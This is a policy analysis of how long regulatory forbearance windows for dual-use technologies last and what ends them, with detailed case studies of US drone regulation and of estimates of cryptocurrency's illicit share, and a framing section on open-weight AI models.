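# Regulatory forbearance for new dual-use technologies: how long it lasts and what ends it

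## What a regulatory forbearance window is

A regulatory forbearance window is a period in which authorities could restrict a technology, or could seek the power to, but mostly do not. It ends with a closing, or crackdown, which is the first binding act that makes ordinary supply or use of the technology unlawful, subject to licensing or practically unavailable. During the window, people buy the technology, build businesses on it and, in some cases, commit crimes with it. Drones, cryptocurrency, file sharing, gene synthesis and encryption have each had such a window. Governments rarely say at the start how long it will last, so companies, users and police have to guess.

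The guess matters most for dual-use technologies. Concern about these grew up with the fear of nuclear proliferation early in the Cold War, and official definitions still vary. Harris (2016), in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*, set several side by side. The European Commission and US export rules look at the item itself and ask whether it has both civil and military uses. A 2004 report from the US National Academy of Sciences looked at the user instead: the same biology can serve human betterment or bioterrorism. Researchers at the University of Maryland went wider still and took in accidents. For forbearance the Academy's approach fits best, once it stretches beyond terrorism. A dual-use technology, then, is one that serves both lawful purposes and seriously harmful ones. (A loose reading would let in kitchen knives, so the stress falls on "seriously".)

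### Four legal forms

Sometimes no law applies to a new technology, as when commercial aviation began. According to the Alliance for Space Development's *Learning Period and Informed Consent*, early operators improved their aircraft quickly and settled on shared standards without a regulator, and the industry sought rules once some operators ignored those standards. The Alliance is an advocacy group arguing for similar leniency towards spacecraft, so its account is probably rosier than what happened.

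In other cases, a law already applies but the authority uses its enforcement discretion, meaning its freedom not to enforce the law. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) long did this with laboratory-developed tests, which are diagnostic tests that a single laboratory both creates and uses. The agency held that they were medical devices but did not make laboratories meet the requirements for devices. Holland (2015), in *Voting for Forbearance*, reserves the word "forbearance" for this situation and defines it as "intentional and revocable government leniency toward violations of the law". Holland studied squatting and street vending in Latin America, but the definition is useful here because it excludes states that lack the staff or means to enforce a law. A forbearing state could enforce the law and chooses not to, so, unlike those states, it can reverse its position at will.

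A legislature can also put forbearance into statute. Since 2004, US law has barred the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), with a few exceptions, from proposing rules for the safety of people aboard commercial spacecraft. This restriction is officially called a "learning period" and ends on 1 January 2028, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of Commercial Human Spaceflight Safety*. The FAA's *Human Space Flight* reports that Congress has extended the period several times, so a statutory end date is rather weak evidence of when a window will end. Agencies sometimes have the power to grant exemptions too. Deacon's *Administrative Forbearance* describes how the Federal Communications Commission brought broadband providers under telephone-style regulation in 2015 and, in the same decision, exempted them from many of the duties that came with it. Such an exemption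 is public and opponents can challenge it in court at once, whereas a quiet decision not to enforce often avoids both publicity and immediate legal challenge.

Finally, a court can keep a forbearance window open when the regulator wants to close it. In 2024 the FDA issued a rule to end its leniency on laboratory developed tests. The rule would have brought most of them under device requirements in five stages by 2028, according to the law firm Haynes Boone's *FDA Reverses Final Rule Regulating Laboratory Developed Tests*. Industry groups sued, and in 2025 a federal court in Texas held that the rule exceeded the agency's authority. The FDA did not appeal and restored the old text in September 2025, according to *FDA Formally Vacates LDT Final Rule* (2025) from AABB, a blood and biotherapies association that had joined the opposition to the rule. The trade publication MedTech Dive describes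 the tests as back under enforcement discretion, but it isn't obvious how much authority the FDA still has over them after the ruling.

These four cases show the legal mechanics of a window, and above all who can end one, though criminal misuse was not the deciding issue in any of them. Where no law applies, a legislature usually has to pass one to end the window. An agency can drop its enforcement discretion on its own, but a court may then object, as happened with the laboratory tests. An exemption lapses unless somebody renews it, and a court's protection lasts until a higher court reverses the ruling or the legislature rewrites the law.

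### Why authorities wait

The most defensible reason for regulators to hold off is that they don't yet know enough about the technology. The American Academy of Actuaries' *The Pacing Problem Unplugged* calls this the "information problem". Regulators who write rules at the first sign of a new technology may see it fizzle out, or may find that they have regulated the wrong thing. Parson, in *Social Control of Technological Risks*, points out that people usually foresee an innovation's benefits, which go to particular people at once, while the harms tend to arrive late, unexpectedly and spread across everybody. A regulator who acts early must therefore weigh a visible loss of benefits against harms that are still conjecture.

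Governments may also hold off on regulating for fear of stifling an industry. In Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a July letter, the chip maker and two dozen other companies and organisations, including Microsoft, Meta and IBM, warned US policymakers against "premature restrictions" that would push innovation overseas. The signatories have money at stake, but that doesn't make the worry groundless. A government that expects to compete with other countries will hear some version of it about almost any new technology.

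The third reason, which may explain as much as the other two, is that often nobody is in charge. AEI's *Governing Emerging Technology in an Age of Policy Fragmentation and Disequilibrium* attributes this to congressional committees and agencies whose boundaries predate the technologies that now cut across them. In other cases, several agencies fight over the same new field. In PYMNTS's *Regulators Look to New Tools, Tactics to Keep Pace with Innovation*, the regulation scholar Cary Coglianese describes such turf wars and a general inertia behind them that often takes "some kind of calamity, some crisis" to overcome.

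### Collingridge's dilemma

The standard account of the risk of waiting to regulate comes from David Collingridge's book *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). Collingridge argued that early in a technology's life, society can still control it but does not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow". Genus and Stirling (2018), in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*, complain that many who cite this passage ignore his proposed ways out, which were to keep several technical options alive, prefer decisions that are easy to reverse, and watch for the point at which a technology becomes entrenched.

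A forbearance window is the period in which knowledge of a technology grows and the ability to control it declines. This dilemma does not yield a date, and its starkest form is wrong because it implies that late control always fails. Parson's counterexample is the car. Millions of polluting cars were on the road before regulators began to clean them up, but the regulators succeeded. It helped that exhaust fumes were a familiar kind of harm even when the engine was new. Parson expects more trouble where the risk depends on how people choose to behave, or where the technology is a diffuse and poorly defined capability, and both conditions apply to deliberate misuse of a general-purpose tool.

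Control also depends on whether a technology has a choke point, meaning a company or place through which most use must pass and where an authority can therefore enforce a rule. Rockets have one because the FAA licenses commercial launches. Gallagher, Rand and colleagues (2023), in *The Desirability and Feasibility of Strategic Trade Controls on Emerging Technologies*, found that controls on hardware may be feasible when a critical part or material has few sources. They expect that attempts to deny access will fail when a technology is almost entirely software.

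### The ratio hypothesis

There is a simple theory of when windows close. It holds that a technology survives while lawful use clearly outweighs unlawful use, and that authorities restrict it when it does not. Call this the ratio hypothesis. Testing it requires a number, the illicit share, which is unlawful use divided by all use:

illicit share = unlawful use / (lawful use + unlawful use)

An illicit share is easy to calculate, but deciding what to count is harder, and the figure is meaningless until its author states whether it is a share of users, transactions, value, files or orders. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 2% of a payment system's users are criminals and that they move 30% of the money. Both figures are correct illicit shares of the same system, one by users and one by value, and somebody who wants a crackdown will quote the second.

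A second difficulty is that "outweighs" is ambiguous. If it means that lawful uses are more numerous, the hypothesis could be proved wrong, for example if authorities banned a technology with a tiny illicit share or tolerated one used mostly by criminals. If it means that the benefits exceed the harms, almost any crackdown fits, because one can always say afterward that the government took the harms very seriously. Only the first meaning is worth testing, since evidence could contradict it.

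The best reason to believe the hypothesis is that lawful users resist control, and a technology with hardly any lawful users has no such defenders. Parson describes how interests gather around a technology once it is in use and then obstruct control. Gallagher and colleagues argue that the bigger the civilian market, the harder it is to design a trade restriction that does not cut profits, slow innovation and provoke domestic opposition. In Holland's survey experiment in Bogotá, 60% of poor voters thought that a candidate who promised not to enforce the law served their interests, against 25% for a candidate who planned to enforce it. Land squatting in Colombia is very different from software use, but the people who would lose from enforcement are in a similar position, and they vote.

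This argument, however, is about the number of lawful users, not their ratio to criminal users. A technology with 100 million users, a tenth of them criminals, has about nine thousand times as many lawful users as one with 10,000 users, of whom one in a hundred is a criminal. The hypothesis implies that the second technology is safer, but the political mechanism that is supposed to support the hypothesis favours the first.

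The best reason to doubt the hypothesis is that the illicit share counts uses and ignores how bad each one is. Civilian nuclear power shows the problem, even though its risk is accidents rather than crime. Parson gives zero projected deaths from the 1979 partial meltdown at Three Mile Island, the one large failure of a commercial reactor in the United States. Chernobyl killed roughly 35 people soon afterwards, with about 4,000 more deaths projected from cancer. Respiratory illness from coal-fired power stations killed an estimated 13,200 Americans in 2010 alone. Yet nuclear power became the model of an industry with precaution built into every layer. The controls are surely part of the reason so few people died, but in that case governments acted on what might happen, and no tally of past harm would have predicted their decision. If Coglianese is right about calamities, a single one can also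 undo the effect of years with a low illicit share.

### Why the question is pressing for AI

An open-weight model is an AI model whose trained parameters, or weights, anyone can download and run. Users can reach a closed model only through its developer, which can monitor use, ban a customer or withdraw the model. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (UK AI Security Institute, July 2026) notes that publishing the weights gives up these options permanently, and that users can often remove a model's trained refusals with little effort. Even the industry letter that Nvidia signed concedes that developers cannot control weights after release.

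Open-weight models are in a forbearance window now, and there are signs of pressure on it from several sides. AISI found that the best open models it tested in 2026 matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months through most of 2025. Most of the capable open models are Chinese, as Hedlin (2026) observes in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, which makes this a question of rivalry as well as safety. In July, the Chinese company Moonshot's Kimi K3 set off an American debate over bans, as Feng (2026) reported in *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans*. The Chinese government is undecided too. In *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, Webster (2026) reads President Xi Jinping's July speech as a call for both openness and control. The think tank CNAS (2026), citing Reuters, describes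 a meeting at which China's Commerce Ministry and three leading AI companies discussed curbs on overseas access, including a possible ban on public release. Timing matters more here than it did for aircraft or laboratory tests because copies of a released model remain after a ban. If regulators close the window a month after a dangerous release, they can restrain only later models.

### The order of the steps

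Estimating how long such a window will stay open requires dates for past ones, so this report begins with how to date a window, using drones as the example. It then measures lawful and unlawful use of cryptocurrency, the best-documented case. The section on file sharing covers how courts have treated the unlawful share of use, and the one on gene synthesis covers how to judge a technology whose misuse is rare but could be catastrophic. The encryption section examines the contest between those who can enforce a restriction and those who will resist it. The report then tests the ratio hypothesis against the record of crackdowns and looks for other causes that end a window. The forecast for open-weight models comes last because it also requires the rules now in force and an estimate of how much people misuse the models.

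## Deciding when a window opened and closed: drones

Past windows are hard to date. The United States left drones alone for three, thirteen or thirty-seven years, depending on which drones and which users one counts, and each answer is reasonable. A forecaster who takes window lengths from several histories that use different dating rules will be averaging numbers that measure different things.

### A rule for dating

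The same four steps will do for any technology.

1. Fix the scope: the country, the users and the products.
2. Date the opening. This is the first day on which ordinary people can buy or use the technology and some authority could restrict it, or could ask for the power to. Where nobody can pin that day down, take the earliest official document which shows that the authority knew about the technology and left it alone.
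3. Date the first tightening, meaning the first binding act that gives ordinary users or sellers a new duty but leaves the activity open to anyone who complies.
4. Date the closing (a ban, a licensing requirement or a practical cut-off) within the chosen scope.

An act is a licence if the authority can refuse an applicant, and a tightening if the authority only records a name and takes a fee. Any act counts from the day people must obey it, even if the regulator promises lenient enforcement at first, because the regulator can end that leniency without passing anything new. Proposals and advice don't count. If a court strikes an act down, it stops counting on the day of the ruling. If a window is still open, its length is given as "at least" the number of years since it opened. Leaving out open windows would make windows look shorter than they are, because long windows are the most likely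 to still be open.

The first step is to define the window's scope, because a single act can close it for some people and leave it open for others. In December 2025, for example, importers lost access to the next year's foreign models, but hobbyists could keep flying the drones they already owned.

### Hobby flying

The FAA had power over aircraft long before drones became a concern, but it chose to advise hobbyists rather than regulate them. In its one-page *Model Aircraft Operating Standards* (1981), it asked them to voluntarily stay below 400 feet, warn the airport when flying within three miles of it, keep away from populated areas and give way to full-sized aircraft. The official who signed the page thought that modellers generally "exercise good judgement". People had flown model aircraft for decades by then, but the 1981 document is the earliest proof that the FAA had considered the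 hobby and decided against rules.

In February 2012 Congress turned that habit into law. Section 336 of the FAA Modernization and Reform Act barred the agency from making rules about model aircraft that met certain conditions. According to State Aviation Journal's *FAA Releases Updated Model Aircraft Guidance*, the owner had to fly strictly for recreation and follow the safety guidelines of a national hobby organisation, normally with an aircraft of no more than 55 pounds. The FAA could still punish anyone who endangered other aircraft.

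The FAA's documents from the next few years can mislead anyone using them to date the window. A memo reproduced in sUAS News' *AC 91-57 (Cancelled)* (2014) dates the end of the 1981 guidelines to October 2014, on the ground that the new law had superseded them. But in September 2015 the FAA announced that it was revising the same guidelines. AVweb's *FAA Updates Model Aircraft Guidance* reports that the new version widened the notice distance to five miles and warned that unsafe flying could lead to enforcement. It was still advice, and the FAA already had the power to punish dangerous flying, so the revision was less of a tightening than it sounds.

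The FAA first tightened its rules on 21 December 2015, when it began requiring owners of drones weighing between 250 grams and 55 pounds to register, for a five-dollar fee. A hobbyist named John Taylor sued, and in May 2017 the federal appeals court in Washington struck down the requirement for hobbyists, agreeing that section 336 forbade this kind of rule. Congress restored the requirement that December, after it had applied to hobbyists for seventeen months and lapsed for seven.

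In October 2018 Congress repealed section 336. Hobbyists now had to pass a safety test, and they needed permission to fly in controlled airspace, such as the area around a busy airport. Under the rule above, this did not close the window, because the test is free, people can correct their wrong answers until they pass, and most of the country's low airspace needs no permission. But the repeal did end the period in which the law barred the FAA from making rules for hobbyists, so 2018 is a defensible end date for somebody who cares more about legal protection than about access.

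Remote ID, the latest new duty for hobbyists, shows why the rule for dating windows needs to specify the day people must comply. In January 2021 the FAA published the requirement that drones broadcast their identity and location in flight. Operators had to comply from 16 September 2023, but because the necessary equipment was in short supply, the agency said it would take owners' difficulties into account until 16 March 2024. Someone could therefore date the requirement to 2021, 2023 or 2024. The right date is 16 September 2023, with the six months of leniency recorded separately.

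### Commercial flying

For businesses, the order of events was almost reversed. In a February 2007 policy notice, the FAA said that nobody could fly an unmanned aircraft in US airspace without specific authority, and that the 1981 guidelines did not cover business use. A farmer could photograph a field with a drone as a hobby, but not to check on the crop.

It was unclear whether that notice was binding. The FAA sought a $10,000 penalty from Raphael Pirker, who had been paid to film the University of Virginia from a small foam aircraft in 2011. In March 2014 a judge at the National Transportation Safety Board, which hears appeals against FAA penalties, dismissed the case, holding that a model aircraft was not an "aircraft" under the FAA's regulations and that the 2007 notice was not a binding rule. In November the full board reversed him, holding that the ban on careless or reckless flying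 covers any device that people use for flight. Because Pirker was charged with reckless flying, the board did not decide whether flying for money was itself unlawful. Pirker settled for $1,100 without admitting wrongdoing.

The FAA's 2007 notice might have closed the window, but by the rule it was probably only sternly worded advice. Businesses nonetheless treated it as a ban, and from September 2014 they sought individual exemptions, which the FAA had begun granting to film companies.

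The rule known as Part 107, in force from 29 August 2016, replaced the queue for individual exemptions. Anyone who passed an aviation exam and a security check could fly a drone of under 55 pounds for business, by day, below 400 feet and within sight. This was looser than the law that the FAA said was in force, but it imposed an exam and a licence on people, such as wedding photographers, who had been flying commercially without asking. Whether the window opened or closed in 2016 therefore depends on whether Part 107 is compared with the FAA's account of the earlier law or with the unregulated flying that was taking place.

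### What anyone measured about misuse

The figures that mattered in 2015 were the drone sightings that pilots reported to the FAA, which rose from 238 in all of 2014 to more than 650 between January and early August 2015. Transportation Secretary Anthony Foxx cited the increase when he announced drone registration that October.

Sighting reports are a weak measure of misuse. The Academy of Model Aeronautics, the hobbyists' national association, reviewed 764 of the FAA's reports in 2015 and found only 27 that explicitly described a near miss. Some of the others were not about drones. The Academy had an interest in a low number. Bard College's Center for the Study of the Drone, which had less of one, classed about a third of 921 incidents as close encounters, roughly ten times the Academy's proportion from much the same records. The difference is mostly because Bard also counted drones that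 had come within a set distance of an aircraft, whether or not the reporter described a near miss.

The later figures are steadier. For some years the FAA has reported more than 100 drone sightings a month near airports, and it had nearly 800,000 drones on its register in 2024. That makes about 1,200 reports a year, or 1.5 for every thousand registered drones. Flights would be a better denominator, but the FAA does not log most of them. If each registered drone flies ten times a year, which is a guess, there is one report for roughly every 6,700 flights.

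This is not the illicit share. Some of the reported drones had permission to be there, and others were birds or balloons. Airport reports also miss unlawful flights elsewhere, such as drug drops into prison yards at night, and the register omits unregistered drones. At most, one can say that reported trouble near airports was rare relative to the number of drones, and that no one had a usable count of unlawful flights when the government acted.

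The worst single incident was at Gatwick, London's second airport, where reports of drones repeatedly shut the runway between 19 and 21 December 2018, disrupting about 1,000 flights and 140,000 passengers. Sussex Police counted 109 sightings by witnesses it thought credible, but never found a drone or a culprit. It paid damages to a couple it had wrongly arrested. A senior detective said there might never have been a drone, but the force later retracted the remark.

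The Gatwick disruption did not close the window for drones, though it may have hardened attitudes. It is the nearest thing drones have had to a focusing event, a sudden, visible harm that puts a problem on the political agenda, but the rules that followed were modest. In March 2019 the British government widened the no-fly zone around airports from one kilometre to about five. Drone registration began that November, but ministers had put it into law in May 2018, seven months before the disruption. In the United States, Congress had repealed the hobbyists' protection before Gatwick.

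### The restriction on foreign-made drones

A different agency closed part of the market, for a different reason. Shenzhen-based DJI sells more than half of the commercial drones in the United States, according to Xinhua's *DJI welcomes U.S. court order to review its "military company" designation* (2026). Xinhua is a Chinese state news agency, but it would have little reason to exaggerate this figure. The US Army told its units to stop flying DJI's drones in 2017, citing cyber security. The Pentagon put the company on its list of alleged Chinese military companies in October 2022. Then, in the defence act of December 2024, Congress named DJI and a second Chinese maker, Autel, and gave the security agencies a year to assess their equipment. If no agency did so, the companies' new products would automatically go onto a list of banned equipment.

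The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) keeps that list, which it calls the Covered List, and may not authorise anything on it. A drone needs a radio link, and a device with a radio generally needs FCC authorisation before anyone can sell it. On 21 December 2025, two days before the one-year period ended, a group of agencies convened by the White House sent the FCC a finding that covered far more than the two companies. The next day, the FCC added all foreign-produced drones and critical components to the list, as its *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau Announces Addition of Uncrewed Aircraft Systems* (2025) records. The law firm Pillsbury points out that the finding did not mention DJI or Autel, and the ban reached even American companies that build their drones abroad.

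Someone who had watched the FAA for ten years would have missed the window closing. The closing was also narrower than the headlines suggested. In its questions and answers on the decision, the FCC (2025) said shops could still import and sell any model the FCC had already authorised, and owners could keep flying theirs.

The agencies cited misuse, but their more specific worries were about manufacturers and the governments above them. Their finding opens with a presidential order on cartels that smuggle fentanyl by drone, and it mentions the World Cup and the Olympics as targets. But it doesn't estimate how many drones or flights are unlawful, and the remedy is poorly suited to stopping smugglers, who could keep the drones they already have or buy American ones. The agencies noted that cartels reportedly use foreign-produced drones, but most drones are foreign. They worried that a foreign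 state could compel a company to hand over footage, or disable a police fleet with a software update. They also wanted an American industry, and wrote that drones "must be produced in the United States".

Congress dealt with misuse by owners separately. It gave state and local police new powers to detect and stop drones, and in July 2026 the FCC cleared the way for them to use the equipment this requires, according to sUAS News' *FCC Takes Quick Action to Support Implementation of SAFER SKIES Act* (2026). It seems that Chinese origin started the process, industrial policy widened it to all foreign makers, and crime was part of the supporting argument.

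### What 2026 added

The first changes loosened the ban. In January the FCC exempted drones that the Pentagon had vetted and drones that qualify as domestic under federal purchasing rules, both until the start of 2027. In June it exempted toy drones. The news site ChinaTechNews reports in *FCC Considers Ban on Military-Grade Drones* (2026) that the agency wants to extend the January exemptions to January 2028, and describes them as relief for non-Chinese products.

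In July the FCC turned to models it had already authorised. Its 17 July notice, *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau and Office of Engineering and Technology Seek Comment* (2026), would bar imports and sales of covered equipment from nine named companies. FCC investigators suspected eight of selling copies of equipment that Congress had singled out, and none of the eight answered the agency's questions properly. The ninth, the farm-drone maker XAG, asked for more time because Chinese export law might forbid it to reply.

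Four days later the FCC (2026) proposed to bar imports and sales of authorised foreign drones that it calls "military-grade". Any one of seven features would be enough, including a thermal camera, a laser scanner, the ability to spray crops, or a take-off weight of 55 pounds or more. Drones built for light shows count as swarms. The proposal exempts American-made drones with the same features, so it restricts drones by both origin and capability. Inside Unmanned Systems' *FCC Widens Drone Crackdown* is therefore half right in describing it as the first proposal to restrict drones by capability rather than by country or maker.

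Many lawful users objected, including sheriffs and farmers, according to TechRadar's *98.6% of respondents to the FCC's 'military-grade' drone ban oppose it*. The percentage mostly reflects who chose to write to the regulator, not public opinion. Timm (2026), in *The “Military-Grade” Drone Ban*, still described the measure as a proposal on 1 December, so it doesn't yet count under the dating rule. Timm fears that the FCC might retroactively prohibit some features, but the FCC's notice would let owners keep flying the drones they have.

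DJI also won a partial victory in August, when a federal appeals court told a lower court to reconsider the Pentagon listing (Godoy and Freifeld 2026, *Chinese drone maker DJI gets fresh chance to escape Pentagon’s blacklist*). The judges found no public explanation of why the Pentagon thought DJI contributed to China's defence industry. Winning that case would not lift the FCC's restriction, which rests on a different finding.

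### How long was it, then?

Cheap camera drones are a better starting point for the window than the model aircraft of 1981. DJI's first Phantom, which was nearly ready to fly out of the box, went on sale in January 2013. Starting instead with Parrot's AR.Drone, which reached shops in 2010, would make the window more than two years longer. The table lists the January 2013 opening alongside the others.

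| Scope | Opening | End | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hobby flying, all model aircraft | June 1981, FAA guidelines | October 2018, repeal of section 336 | 37.3 years |
| Hobby flying, protected by statute | February 2012, section 336 | October 2018, repeal | 6.6 years |
| Business flying | June 1981, FAA guidelines | February 2007, FAA policy notice | 25.7 years |
| Camera drones, until the first tightening | January 2013, first Phantom | December 2015, registration | 3.0 years |
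| New foreign-made models | January 2013, first Phantom | December 2025, FCC listing | 13.0 years |
| Hobby flying with camera drones | January 2013, first Phantom | still open in December 2026 | at least 13.9 years |

The spread in these lengths affects any forecast based on them. A hazard rate is the chance per year that a window still open will close, and the crudest estimate from a single case is one divided by the number of years the window lasted. That gives about 3% a year for the 37-year figure, 8% for the 13-year figure and 15% for the 6.6-year figure. These starting probabilities differ more than fivefold for the same country and the same broad technology, even before considering causes.

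The 37-year figure is the least useful, because the kind of drone that later alarmed people did not exist for the first three decades. The 26-year figure for business flying has the same flaw, and it ends with a notice of doubtful legal force. The best figures for comparison with other technologies are 3 years to the first tightening and 13 years to the closing of the window for new foreign models, along with the fact that the window for hobby flying has never closed. Even the 13-year figure needs a caveat, because the window would probably not have closed in this way if the drone industry had been based in the United States.

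Thirteen years may also be a poor guide to the next case, because legislators may try to act sooner. In a November 2026 report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee and the House select committee on the Chinese Communist Party cited DJI as a precedent in which the response "came far too late".

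## Measuring lawful and unlawful use: cryptocurrency

Nobody could count unlawful drone flights because most flights aren't logged. Bitcoin, the first and largest cryptocurrency, is easier to study because its blockchain, a public ledger that anyone can download, contains every payment since January 2009. But the ledger identifies payers and payees only by strings of characters called addresses, and it doesn't show what the money bought. To estimate the illicit share, researchers must work out which addresses belong to the same owner and which belong to criminals. Published estimates range from 0.14% to 49%, and differences in what researchers chose to count explain more of that range than any change in crime.

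### From known criminals to unknown ones

Foley, Karlsen and Putniņš (2019), in *Sex, drugs, and bitcoin*, made the best-known high estimate. They took every bitcoin transaction up to April 2017 and first grouped the addresses by owner. If somebody pays from addresses A and B in one transaction, the same person must hold the keys to both. If another payment comes from B and C, all three addresses have one owner. This gave about 106 million users, which is too many because the rule misses some links and so counts some people more than once.

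They then removed everything they did not regard as trade: fees, miners' rewards, the "change" that bitcoin returns to a payer, payments under a dollar, and every transaction with a currency exchange. Leaving out the exchanges suited their aim of measuring purchases of goods and services, but it affected the result more than any of the modelling that followed.

Next they compiled a list of known criminals. Court records and news reports of police seizures yielded only 1,016. They found over six million more by listing everyone who had sent bitcoin to, or received it from, the central accounts of 17 darknet markets, which are hidden websites that sell drugs and other contraband. Another 448 came from darknet forums, where sellers post their addresses. Together, the people on the list accounted for 5.9% of all users and 32% of transactions.

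To find the criminals who were not on the list, Foley and colleagues used two methods. One was network clustering, which judges people by the company they keep:

1. Put everyone on the list in a criminal group and everyone else in a lawful group.
2. Take each user in turn. If the proportion of their transactions with their own group is at least as large as that group's proportion of all transactions, leave them there. Otherwise move them to the other group.
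3. Repeat until a full pass moves nobody.

Suppose, for illustration, that the lawful group makes 60% of all transactions. If a user in that group makes only half their transactions with lawful users, the algorithm moves them to the criminal group because their share is below 60%. The algorithm can also move people on the original list, and it classified about 3% of them as lawful.

The other method, detection-controlled estimation, deals with the fact that police do not catch criminals at random. A short list of known criminals could mean that there are few criminals or that the police are bad at finding them. Foley and colleagues therefore estimated two things at once:

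chance of being on the list = chance of being mainly criminal × chance that such a criminal gets listed

The data show only the product of two chances: that a user is a criminal, and that a criminal is detected. Separating them requires a fact about users that affects one chance but not the other. For criminality, the study used "tumbling", which means paying a service to shuffle one's coins and hide their origin. When police seize a market's central account, they take every customer's coins, tumbled or not, so tumbling suggests crime without changing the odds of a seizure. For detection, the study used whether someone had started using bitcoin before October 2013, when the FBI raided Silk Road, the first big darknet market. People who started later could be caught only in later seizures. This second measure is weaker, since early users were more often criminals, but the results changed little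 when the study let the start date affect both chances. The estimates imply that about one criminal in four was on the list.

Clustering put 29% of users in the criminal group, and the detection model put 23% in it. For transactions, the two methods' estimates differed by no more than one percentage point. This agreement gives only limited support to the estimates, because both methods start from the same list, and nearly everyone on it was a darknet customer. Foley and colleagues acknowledge that they probably missed crimes with no link to darknet markets, such as some thefts and ransom payments.

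The criminal share of bitcoin use depends on the measure. Averaging the two methods gives 26% of users, 46% of transactions, 23% of dollar value and 49% of holdings. Criminals paid often and in small amounts, so their share of transactions was twice their share of value. Their share of holdings is an average over the years, and it is high because criminals owned much of the bitcoin when few other people had any. Even so, the typical criminal held about half as much as the typical lawful user.

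The averages also obscure a steep fall in the illicit share, which happened while the amount of crime grew. For much of the period, criminals made between 60% and 80% of transactions. Then, between the start of 2016 and April 2017, the number of lawful users rose from about 21 million to 77 million, while the number of criminals rose from 21 million to 27 million.

### Why later estimates are so much lower

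Makarov and Schoar (2021), in *Blockchain Analysis of the Bitcoin Market*, found that illegal transactions, scams and gambling together made up less than 3% of bitcoin volume. They contrast this with the earlier paper's 46%, but that figure is a share of transactions and theirs is a share of value. The earlier paper's comparable figure, by value, is 23%.

Most of the remaining gap comes from how the studies treat exchanges. Makarov and Schoar included them and found that trading through exchanges and similar firms was about 80% of real volume. Of every $100 of trade that Foley and colleagues kept, $23 was criminal. If that $100 is only a fifth of the total, the total is $500 and the illicit share is 4.6%. This estimate is crude, since the two studies cover different years, but it accounts for most of the gap without changing the amount of trade counted as criminal.

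The two papers also disagree about how to count criminals. Thieves and drug sellers often pass money through long chains of short-lived addresses to avoid being traced. Clustering counts these addresses as additional criminals and their transfers as additional crime, which, according to Makarov and Schoar, greatly overstates the total. Their own method tends to understate it, because it relies on a database of 1,043 identified businesses, markets and attackers and so misses criminals nobody had identified. Their 3% also includes gambling, which is legal in many places and made up over two-fifths of that share in 2020, by their figures.

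Two firms that trace cryptocurrency for police and exchanges publish the figures that politicians usually quote. Both cover many cryptocurrencies and count money arriving at addresses that they have linked to criminals. Chainalysis' *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025) put these receipts at $40.9 billion for 2024, or 0.14% of volume. TRM Labs' *2026 Crypto Crime Report* (2026) gave $64.5 billion for the same year, or 1.3%, and $158 billion for 2025, or 1.2%. TRM's share for 2024 is about nine times Chainalysis', although it counted only about 1.6 times as much crime. The rest of the difference comes from the total volume each firm used, which dividing each sum by its share puts at about $29 trillion for Chainalysis and $5 trillion for TRM. TRM's total is smaller because it strips out more of the automated trading that moves money without anybody buying anything.

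TRM now prefers to compare criminal receipts with the money that leaves exchanges and similar services, because it considers this the money people can actually spend. By this measure, the criminal share was 2.7% in 2025. The usual method adds a lawful dollar to the denominator each time it changes hands, but adds a criminal dollar to the numerator only when the criminal first receives it. TRM's measure partly corrects this imbalance. Chainalysis counts laundering separately, and Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) gives the Chainalysis total for 2025 as more than $82 billion.

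There are several other ways to misread such figures:

- **Late discoveries.** The firms keep finding criminal addresses, so old totals rise. Chainalysis first gave $24.2 billion for 2023 and a year later $46.1 billion. Its 2024 figure therefore looked like a fall when it came out. By January 2026 the firm had raised it to $57.2 billion, according to Torpey, in *Illicit Crypto Flows Climbed to $154 Billion in 2025*, which turned the fall into a rise.
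- **Crime that starts elsewhere.** Both firms leave out most ordinary crime, such as drug dealing for cash, whose proceeds later move into cryptocurrency. On a blockchain those payments look like anyone else's.
- **Displacement.** In August 2016 the darknet market AlphaBay began to accept Monero, a currency built to hide its users. Foley and colleagues found that criminals then made about 90,000 fewer bitcoin transactions a day, relative to lawful users. Bitcoin's share improved, but the crime may simply have moved, and Chainalysis does not cover Monero.
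- **Sanctions that create the crime.** Of TRM's $158 billion for 2025, $72 billion went through A7A5, a Russian token pegged to the rouble. TRM itself says that not all of this was sanctions evasion. Governments made the flows illicit by sanctioning the businesses behind them, so in this case policy moved the number.

Transparency International U.S. (2026), which campaigns against corruption and wants tighter rules, concedes that no single estimate captures the scale precisely.

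### Shares and ratios

Whether lawful use outweighs unlawful use depends on the ratio of lawful to unlawful use, which is (1 − *s*) / *s*, where *s* is the illicit share.

| Estimate | Years | What it counts | Illicit share | Lawful to unlawful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Foley and colleagues | 2009–2017 | bitcoin users | 26% | 2.8 to 1 |
| Foley and colleagues | 2009–2017 | transactions, without exchanges | 46% | 1.2 to 1 |
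| Foley and colleagues | 2009–2017 | dollar value, without exchanges | 23% | 3.3 to 1 |
| Foley and colleagues | 2009–2017 | holdings | 49% | 1 to 1 |
| Makarov and Schoar | to 2021 | bitcoin value, with exchanges | under 3% | over 32 to 1 |
| Chainalysis | 2024, first report | value, many currencies | 0.14% | about 700 to 1 |
| TRM Labs | 2025 | value, many currencies | 1.2% | 82 to 1 |

The rows differ in years, units and currencies, so the table does not show that the ratio of lawful to unlawful bitcoin use rose 600-fold. The ratios are also sensitive to small changes in the unlawful share. When Chainalysis raised its 2024 unlawful total to $57.2 billion, the share rose from 0.14% to about 0.20% if the denominator did not change, which cuts the ratio from 700 to 500. "Lawful" here only means that nobody has identified the user as a criminal, so the ratios in the last three rows are likely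 to be too high.

### What governments did

American authorities regulated bitcoin lightly when the illicit share of its use was highest. In March 2013 the Treasury's anti-money-laundering bureau, FinCEN, issued guidance that treated bitcoin exchanges as money transmitters, which must register with it and report suspicious payments. People who only bought or spent bitcoin had no new duties. That October the FBI shut Silk Road and arrested its founder. The government later auctioned the seized bitcoin to the public, treating it as lawful property rather than contraband. Officials had no estimate of the illicit share, since Foley and colleagues published theirs years later, but they knew about the drug markets and chose to pursue those rather than bitcoin itself. If policy followed anything measurable, it was the total value of illicit transactions, which was still small.

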